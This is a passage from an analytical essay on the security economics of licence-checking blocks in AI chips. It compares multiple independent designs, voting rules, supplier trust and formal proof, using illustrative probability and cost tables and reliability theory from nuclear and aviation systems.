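The numerator is the expected prize, and the denominator is the expected number of searches. The table gives the result for V = $300 million. Its last column uses the earlier example of shared difficulty, in which one job in five contains a trap that catches most teams.

| Designs on every path | Highest worthwhile search cost, unrelated bugs | Highest worthwhile search cost, shared traps |
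|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $33 million |
| 3 | $1.9 million | $23 million |
| 5 | $77,000 | $13 million |

If the designs' bugs are unrelated, a search that costs $5 million is worthwhile for an attacker facing two designs but not three. The same search is worthwhile against all five if the design teams tend to make the same mistakes. How much extra designs deter attackers therefore depends heavily on how similar the teams' mistakes are, which nobody has measured for security blocks.

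The attackers in Petrie's billion-dollar project may not care about profit. They could spend $200 million on each of five designs, and would fail only if at least one design had no exploitable bug they could find. Against them, each new design helps mainly by adding another chance that one is sound, since the extra expense matters little.

### What the chipmaker pays

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of designing, verifying and integrating a small security circuit, and the partial figures vary a lot. Building and verifying access controls for OpenTitan took three person-months, while the verified compiler CompCert took three person-years and seL4 took 13 person-years. In 2024, Petrie guessed that engineers would need about three months to build a proof of concept of his firmware lock.

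Suppose each block design takes ten person-years at $300,000 a year, or $3 million. Four extra designs then cost $12 million, which is $12 per chip if the chipmaker produces a million chips. Even if the cost were ten times as high, it would be 0.4% of the price of a $30,000 chip. The extra designs don't have to take up much more silicon, because they can replace some copies of the first design.

Delaying the chip could cost far more than the added designs. A company that sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each takes in $2.5 billion a month, so a month's delay would postpone income worth about 200 times the assumed cost of the four designs. Petrie concedes that adding thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and each of the five types would need its own layout, timing analysis and factory tests.

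Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that most chip projects are late and that verification takes about half of project time. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version succeeded, compared with 14.4% in 2024. The survey relies on reports from 604 participants about many kinds of chip, so it cannot show how much five small blocks would add to a delay. But engineers who are already behind schedule will be reluctant to check four more designs.

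### More designs, more false locks

If each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it reject valid licences, and any one of them can stop the chip, five designs have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of at least one such flaw. Every chip contains all five designs, so this is the chance that an entire production run has the flaw, not the share of chips that would stop.

The chance of a false lock depends much less on independence than the chance of a bypass does. It would be 1% if all five designs had exactly the same false-lock flaws, and no pattern of flaws could raise it above 5%. Shared mistakes make a bypass much more likely but can only reduce the risk of a false lock.

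A false lock could easily be the largest cost of adding designs. A million chips at $30,000 each are worth $30 billion. If each design had a 1% chance of a flaw that made all the chips useless, going from one design to five would add about $1.2 billion to the expected loss, a hundred times the assumed cost of creating the four extra designs. If testing reduced that chance to one in 10,000 per design, the added loss would be about $12 million, roughly the same as that cost.

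Petrie thinks standard chip-testing methods can control this risk, and that is probably right for common faults. Ordinary licensed use exercises every block, so a few months with prototypes would expose a block that often rejected valid licences. Faults that take years to appear are harder to catch, and the alternative designs introduce some of them.

Petrie's stored-counter block uses up one of its roughly 2,000 antifuses with each licence, and a chip needs a new licence after every restart. An owner who restarted a chip three times a day would use up the antifuses in less than two years. The block, working as designed, would then permanently lock a licensed chip.

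The block without cryptography has a similar weakness. Each licence reveals up to 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and Petrie assumes that restarts are rare. With daily restarts, an eavesdropper would have roughly half the secret after 138 licences, which would take four and a half months instead of five years. The authorizer would then have to choose between revealing the rest of the secret and refusing licences to a legitimate owner. Petrie's main block has neither problem.

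### Letting the other types overrule one

A voting rule reduces false locks by letting the chip run even if some types of block don't approve. If four approvals out of five are enough, a fault in one type no longer stops the chip, but an attacker has to defeat only four types. As before, the table assumes that each design has a 0.2 chance of an exploitable bug and a 1% chance of a false-lock flaw, and that the false-lock flaws are unrelated.

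| Approvals needed | Chance of a bypass, unrelated bugs | Chance of a bypass, shared traps | Chance of a false lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 19% | 0.001% |
| One design only | 20% | 20% | 1% |

Requiring four of five approvals instead of all five makes a false lock 50 times less likely. If the designs' bugs are unrelated, it also makes a bypass 21 times more likely, but both failures are still less likely than with a single design. With shared traps, most of the protection against a bypass disappears, and the four extra designs mainly improve reliability.

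The chip also needs a way to count the votes. A counting circuit with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, so engineers can check them all, and a logic bug is unlikely. Physical tampering is a greater danger, because one edit to the circuit would defeat all five blocks at that place. The chipmaker could avoid a counting circuit by building a separate route through each possible set of four types, but that takes five routes instead of one.

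Aarne and Petrie choose the strictest rule for their processors from rival blocs, locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. This rule suits countries that fear each other's back doors more than they fear a shutdown. A company renting out chips would probably make the opposite choice.

### More suppliers to trust

Independent designs will often come from different companies, any of which might be dishonest. Adding suppliers makes it harder for a dishonest one to unlock chips but easier for some supplier to stop legitimate work, leak data or tamper with computations.

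| Harm | Dishonest suppliers needed if all five types must approve | If four of five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking chips | Five | Four |
| Stopping chips | One | Two |
| Leaking data | One | One |

If each supplier has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of five is dishonest is again 4.9%. Under a strict rule, no one supplier could unlock the chip, but any of them could stop it. The rule therefore meets only half of the standard Reber sets for Nvidia's products, that no single weakness should be able to compromise a system or shut it down.

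Voting does not prevent leaks, because a block can send data out without the other blocks' approval. Suppose a dishonest supplier provides 2,000 of the 10,000 blocks on each chip and hides data in their 16-byte nonces. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that renews its licences twice a day, the supplier could send out 640 megabytes a day. A terabyte of model weights would take more than four years to leak this way, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit into two nonces. The chipmaker can limit the damage by choosing which data each block handles. A block that receives only one bit of a packet's address has much less to leak than one that adds numbers for the main computation.

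Petrie's principle that everything outside a block is untrusted protects the block from the rest of the chip, but leaves the owner exposed to a malicious block. Ordinary testing is not much help against a supplier who hides a circuit in the block, because the circuit can stay inactive until it receives a secret signal.

Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that University of Florida researchers built as an example. They hid a circuit in part of an AES cipher. The circuit waits for three particular bytes, then leaks the secret key one bit at a time through a status light. Random inputs would trigger it on about six clock cycles in a hundred million. A real supplier could use a 16-byte signal, which random tests would practically never produce.

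The researchers' AI assistant, VeriChat, detected that the circuit had more memory elements than it needed and ran a formal check proving that it could leak data. The researchers had planted the circuit, so this is weak evidence that the tool would find an unknown one. But a proof that covers every input is a much better defence than random testing, provided the specification forbids whatever the hidden circuit does.

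Petrie's supply-chain checks would help too. Auditors can find a back door in RTL that suppliers disclose, and photographs of sample chips can show whether the factory added anything later. Together with proof, these checks go well beyond ordinary testing, but the chipmaker has to repeat them for every design. Aarne and Petrie point out that commercial chip developers often compromise on security testing when rushing to release products, and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result. A contract with five suppliers would need to give outside auditors the RTL and enough time to examine it.

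### What AI does to both sides

AI makes it easier to search for bugs. *The Software Industry's Andromeda Strain*, a newspaper column on allAfrica, reports that a new AI model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It cites, as an example, video-processing code from 2003 that security experts and automated tools had examined for two decades. Software is only loosely comparable to a fixed circuit with one job, but there is now some evidence about chips too.

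In *Mjolnir*, AI agents scanned 23,500 lines of RTL from Earl Grey, the OpenTitan chip design. They reported five security bugs, each with a test that triggers it in simulation, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all five. The scan cost $146.16 in model charges, or about $29 per bug, excluding the engineers' time. The researchers are withholding the details until the bugs are fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they are. The paper's definition of a security bug includes flaws that only stop a chip from working, so possibly none of the five is as serious as a bypass.

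The same study compared two of Google's models on 34 known security bugs in the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips. Gemini 3.8 Flash found ten and Gemini 4 Argon found 17. The published counts imply that Argon found all ten of Flash's bugs. A chipmaker that used Flash and fixed everything it found would therefore have left seven bugs that an attacker could find with Argon. Chips stay in use for years, so attackers will be able to use models that did not exist when engineers finished the design.

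Defenders can narrow that gap by running a model many times. When the researchers scanned one part of Caliptra's firmware five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, they got 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A hundred scans at about $180 each would cost about $18,000. Attackers can repeat scans too, and they can check the results more easily, because someone with a locked chip could try every suspected bug on it instead of relying on a review. In the test on known bugs, *Mjolnir*'s review stages on Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 bugs that its own agents had found.

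Cheap searches also weaken the economic argument for extra designs. In the break-even example, any thorough search that costs less than $77,000 is worthwhile even against five designs with unrelated bugs. A $146 scan is not thorough, and turning a bug into a working exploit takes more effort. But if AI reduces the whole cost to thousands of dollars per design, searching five designs will cost the attacker little more than searching one. Extra designs would then protect the chip only if at least one had no exploitable bug that the attacker's tools could find.

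AI is also reducing the work needed to write designs. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their company's AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into the layout of a complete processor in 12 hours. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the company had tested the processor only in simulation, using an academic model of a factory process. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first agent needed very precise specifications, and mentions a criticism that the underlying models may have seen similar processors in their training data. The later agent designed an AI accelerator in about 80 hours.

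A licence-checking block is probably simpler than that accelerator, so writing five versions of its RTL may soon cost very little. But the five may well be too similar, given how often AI-written programs made the same geometry mistake. Most of the chipmaker's cost also comes from checking the designs, fitting them into the chip and dealing with any false locks, rather than from writing the RTL.

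AI may also reduce the cost of checking. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Architect Labs had its AI write a processor's specification in a language that translates into a form a proof checker can read. The company has not made the processor in silicon. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9% describe it as broadly integrated.

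It is unclear whether the chipmaker or the attacker gains more. The chipmaker can search for bugs first and correct the RTL before production, but the attacker can search later with better models. If small blocks contain few bugs, the chipmaker may find and fix them all in its early searches. If the blocks contain subtle bugs that current tools miss, the attacker gains a lot, because the chipmaker cannot repair the chips it has sold.

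Nobody appears to have measured how much more it costs to defeat two separately designed security blocks with an AI system than to defeat one. Existing tests measure other things. *HWE-Bench* (2026), for example, gives AI agents a description of a hardware bug and tests whether they can repair it. A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Five teams could each design the block without contact with each other, and researchers could give the same AI system a fixed budget to attack one design, then two, then all five. Repeating the attacks a year later with newer models would show how quickly the protection weakens.

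## Combining different designs with proof

A chipmaker that wants both several designs and proofs must pay for them from one budget. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) describes the general problem of dividing a fixed sum between redundancy (more copies), diversity (more designs) and hardening (better designs) to minimize the remaining risk. Its cost model counts the cost of every copy separately but the cost of each design only once. This fits chips, since 2,000 copies of a verified block need no more proof than one.

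Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, works through a simpler version in which an attacker has to beat n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If the failures are unrelated, the attacker succeeds with probability pⁿ. To allow for similar defences, Lohn multiplies this by fⁿ⁻¹, where f is a dependence factor. If f is 2, each defence after the first is twice as likely to fail once the ones before it have failed.

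Lohn also assumes that better defences cost more, with a price that rises as p falls. In the table, halving a design's chance of a flaw doubles its price, and the whole budget buys one design with a 0.1 chance of a flaw. (This leaves out the limit that Lohn places on how good any defence can be.)

| Designs bought | Chance that each is flawed | All flawed, unrelated flaws | All flawed, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
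| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.50 |

Four designs are best if their flaws are unrelated, though three are nearly as good. When f is 2, the best number drops to two, and buying five is much worse than buying one. Lohn writes that quantity becomes a worse substitute for quality when defences tend to fail together. He offers the model as an aid to intuition. Its price curve may not suit formal proof, because a proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once.

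### A complex system backed by a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, study a case in which diversity and proof support each other. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in every thousand times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. It might have no design faults at all, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect".

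Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. That cannot happen if A works or if B is perfect, so the only dangerous case is that A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about that case, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

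P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B.

The last step works because B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so knowing that B is imperfect does not help someone who already knows p_A predict whether A will fail on this particular demand.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, both systems fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. Of 100 power stations with such a pair, 99 would have a perfect B, and their reactors would always shut down. In the other, B may fail every time, so the station would rely on A alone and its reactor would fail to shut down once in a thousand demands. The average over all 100 is one failure in 100,000 demands.

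The same multiplication would be wrong for two systems that both have faults, because under the Eckhardt–Lee model they tend to fail together, to a degree that engineers can rarely estimate. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by assuming that a flawed B fails whenever A does, so their bound holds even if B's faults are identical to A's. The bound is pessimistic, since a B with one obscure fault would in practice still catch most of A's failures.

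A design that has been proved correct can still be imperfect, because the specification used in the proof may be mistaken. A proof is therefore a reason to lower p_B, but not to set it to zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing this kind of probability.

### When nobody knows the two probabilities

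The bound treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be correlated. If A fails in testing, the assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. The average of p_A × p_B is then higher than the product of the two averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that the two systems share a fault, and assuming that if they do, both fail for certain. The bound becomes

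C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates if there is no shared fault. For C they suggest 0.00001, borrowing a limit that British nuclear guidance places on claims about common causes. With the earlier figures for A and B, the total is about 0.00002. If engineers then improved both systems until P_A and P_B were each 0.0001, the product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve.

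In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) call C the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. People are worse at judging how two uncertain things are linked than at judging each one separately, and they usually have little evidence about the link. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore ask what follows if assessors state their confidence in each system but say nothing about the link.

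If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, they can be at least 90% confident that the product is below 1 in 10 million. Littlewood and Rushby give the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". But the average risk could still be as high as 5%, because both doubts may concern the same possibility, and the assessors have not ruled out that A always fails and B is flawed.

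Ruling out extreme cases helps a great deal. If the same assessors were also certain that p_A was below 1 in 1,000 and p_B below 1 in 10, Littlewood and Povyakalo's second formula would give an upper bound of about 5 in a million on the average risk. For a chipmaker, this suggests spending some of the budget on finding out how bad a block could be, as well as on improving the best estimate.

### From a reactor to a licence block

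On a chip, A could be Petrie's main block, which has signature arithmetic and a random number generator. B could be his block without cryptography, which also generates random nonces but checks each licence by comparing it with stored secret bits. B may be the easiest of Petrie's designs to prove correct because it has no signature arithmetic. If every path runs through both blocks, either one can stop the chip, just as either system at Sizewell B can stop the reactor.

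The probabilities need new meanings, though. Nobody sends a security block random demands in the hope that it will fail. The chance that A fails on a random demand has to become a, the chance that an attacker with a certain budget finds a working exploit for A. The chance that B is imperfect becomes q, the chance that B contains any exploitable bug. If anyone who defeats A gets B's bug for free, the attacker unlocks the path with probability at most

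P(exploit found for A, given that B is flawed) × q.

Replacing the first factor with *a* and multiplying is much less justified here than in the reactor case. A reactor's next demand is random, and that randomness makes A's failure independent of B's imperfection. An attacker chooses the input, so the main uncertainty is whether A's design has a bug the attacker can find, and the same difficulty may have misled both teams. In the earlier example of hidden traps, each design had a 0.2 chance of an exploitable bug. If B turns out to be flawed, the job probably contains a trap, and A's chance rises to 0.65. The risk that both are flawed is then 0.13, whereas simple multiplication gives 0.04.

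The attacker's chance of exploiting logic bugs in both blocks can never exceed q, whether or not the blocks share mistakes and however long the attacker searches. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, the longer a chip stays in use, the more time adversaries have to look for a way past its security. The value of a will therefore rise over the years, and better AI tools will raise it further. But q does not change after manufacture, because B either has a bug or does not. If q is 0.02 and the flaws are unrelated, raising a from 0.2 to 1 raises the risk from 0.004 to its maximum of 0.02.

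Measuring *a* is harder than measuring its counterpart in a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby say that random testing can support claims of failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided each kind of demand is as frequent in the tests as in real use, but attacks have no such frequencies for the tests to match. The chipmaker could pay a red team a fixed sum to attack A, but a failed attack would show little about what ten times the money could do. Littlewood and Strigini think statistical forecasts are close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, so estimates for those attacks would have to rely on expert judgement.

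The chipmaker also can't settle for a B that almost never fails, because an attacker needs only one input that works. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reactor argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which is a sensible relaxation for a reactor but not for a chip that must resist attack.

Also, q covers only logic bugs. It leaves out the risks that B's random numbers are predictable or that someone guesses a licence after learning part of its stored secret.

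### A flaw that defeats every design

The allowance for shared faults extends easily to more than two designs. Let b be the chance of one flaw that defeats every design, such as a mistake in a common specification. If there is no such flaw, let each of K designs have its own exploitable bug with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker who must defeat all K designs then succeeds with probability

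b + (1 − b) × p^K.

The table uses b = 0.02 and p = 0.2. Both are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for security blocks.

| Designs (K) | Total risk, b = 0.02 | Total risk, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.0592 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0179 |
| 4 | 0.0216 | 0.0116 |
| 5 | 0.0203 | 0.0103 |
| 6 | 0.0201 | 0.0101 |

With five designs, nearly all the remaining risk comes from b. Adding a sixth lowers the total from 0.0203 to 0.0201, while halving b lowers it to 0.0103. A second or third design is still well worth adding, because each removes far more risk than halving b would. Once there are three designs, halving b removes more risk than adding another.

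The lower limit on risk in this table comes partly from the formula's assumption that a flaw affects either one design or all of them. Many shared difficulties lead most teams, but not all, to make mistakes. In the example with hidden traps, five designs leave a risk of 0.066 and a sixth would lower it to 0.052. That reduction is much larger than the formula gives, though it starts from a higher risk. Whether a sixth team is worth paying for depends a good deal on which model is closer to the truth.

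Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft incident that shows how a common flaw can defeat an independent check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft had put the "healthiest" in charge, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel in the tanks and could have raised the alarm, but the warning computer used its readings only if both control computers had failed. The designers' misjudgement of what counted as healthy had disabled both the pumps and the warning.

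A chip could have the same weakness if a shared circuit decided which blocks were working and disregarded the rest. Littlewood and Rushby propose having the simple monitor check a property taken directly from the safety case, such as whether fuel is properly distributed among the tanks, instead of the component's detailed requirements, which may be wrong. Licence blocks could use the same approach. One team could work from a full description of the licensing protocol, while another could start from the top-level rule that the chip must never do more work than the authorizer has allowed, and write its own detailed specification. A mistake in the protocol document would then be less likely to affect both blocks, though a mistake in the rule would still affect both.

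### Three ways to spend $15 million

In the earlier cost example, each block design cost $3 million, so five would cost $15 million. The same money could buy one design proved in depth, or three proved designs, at $5 million each, that use different specifications, cryptography and tools.

The comparison assumes that a $3 million design has p = 0.2 and that p is inversely proportional to spending. This makes p 0.12 for each of the three designs and 0.04 for the single one. The comparison also assumes that b is 0.02 for the single design and that the differences among the three designs halve it to 0.01. The first row of the table uses these assumptions, and the other rows change them. All the inputs are again illustrative.

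| Assumptions | One design proved in depth | Three different proved designs | Five lightly checked designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending steadily lowers p, and deliberate differences halve b | 0.059 | **0.012** | 0.020 |
| Flaws common to all designs are rare (b = 0.001 in every plan) | 0.041 | 0.0027 | **0.0013** |
| Only the full $15 million buys a finished proof, and the same work lowers b to 0.005 | **0.006** | 0.018 | 0.020 |

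Three different designs have the lowest total in the first row, even if making them different costs money. If it used up $2 million of each design's budget, p would go back to 0.2 and the total would be 0.018, still the lowest of the three. With the original budget, b doesn't have to halve for three designs to beat five. It only has to fall below about 0.0186, a cut of 7%. Two designs at $7.5 million each would leave a risk of 0.016.

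Five designs do better if shared flaws are rare, because almost all the risk then comes from unrelated bugs, which extra designs are good at stopping. The rarity of shared flaws is the hardest assumption to justify, given how often separate programmers and AI agents have made the same mistakes. The comparison also leaves out false locks, which become more likely with each added design.

The single design has the lowest total in the last row partly because a finished proof cuts p to 0.001, while p stays at 0.2 for the other two plans. If b stayed at 0.02, the single design's total would be 0.021, the highest of the three. The extra effort must therefore also uncover mistakes in the specification, for example because the team has time to plant bugs and see which ones its proof misses.

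That last row seems unlikely for a circuit this small. At $300,000 per person-year, $5 million pays for almost 17 person-years. seL4 took 13, and it is far larger than a licence block. Some of the money has to go on layout and testing, but the rest seems enough for three finished proofs, and perhaps five. If every plan can finish its proofs, p hardly matters and the plan with the lowest b is best.

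Experiments offer little help in choosing these numbers. *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) compared voting between separately written versions with run-time assertions, testing, code reading and static data-flow analysis. In *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues had 34 teams write versions of a flight-control application and used the faults in them to evaluate both testing and fault tolerance. These are the closest published comparisons of added diversity with added checking, but neither used formal proof or included an attacker searching for a single bad input.

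With so little evidence about how similar the designs' flaws would be, dividing the money unevenly may be safer. Suppose the chipmaker spends $9 million on the simplest of the three designs and $3 million on each of the others. The simplest then has a p of 0.067 and the others 0.2. If their flaws are unrelated, the total risk rises only slightly, from 0.012 with an even split to 0.013. If the flaws overlap as much as possible, the total risk, leaving b aside, equals the lowest p of the three, because any one sound block still stops the attacker. That is 0.067 with the uneven split and 0.12 with the even one.
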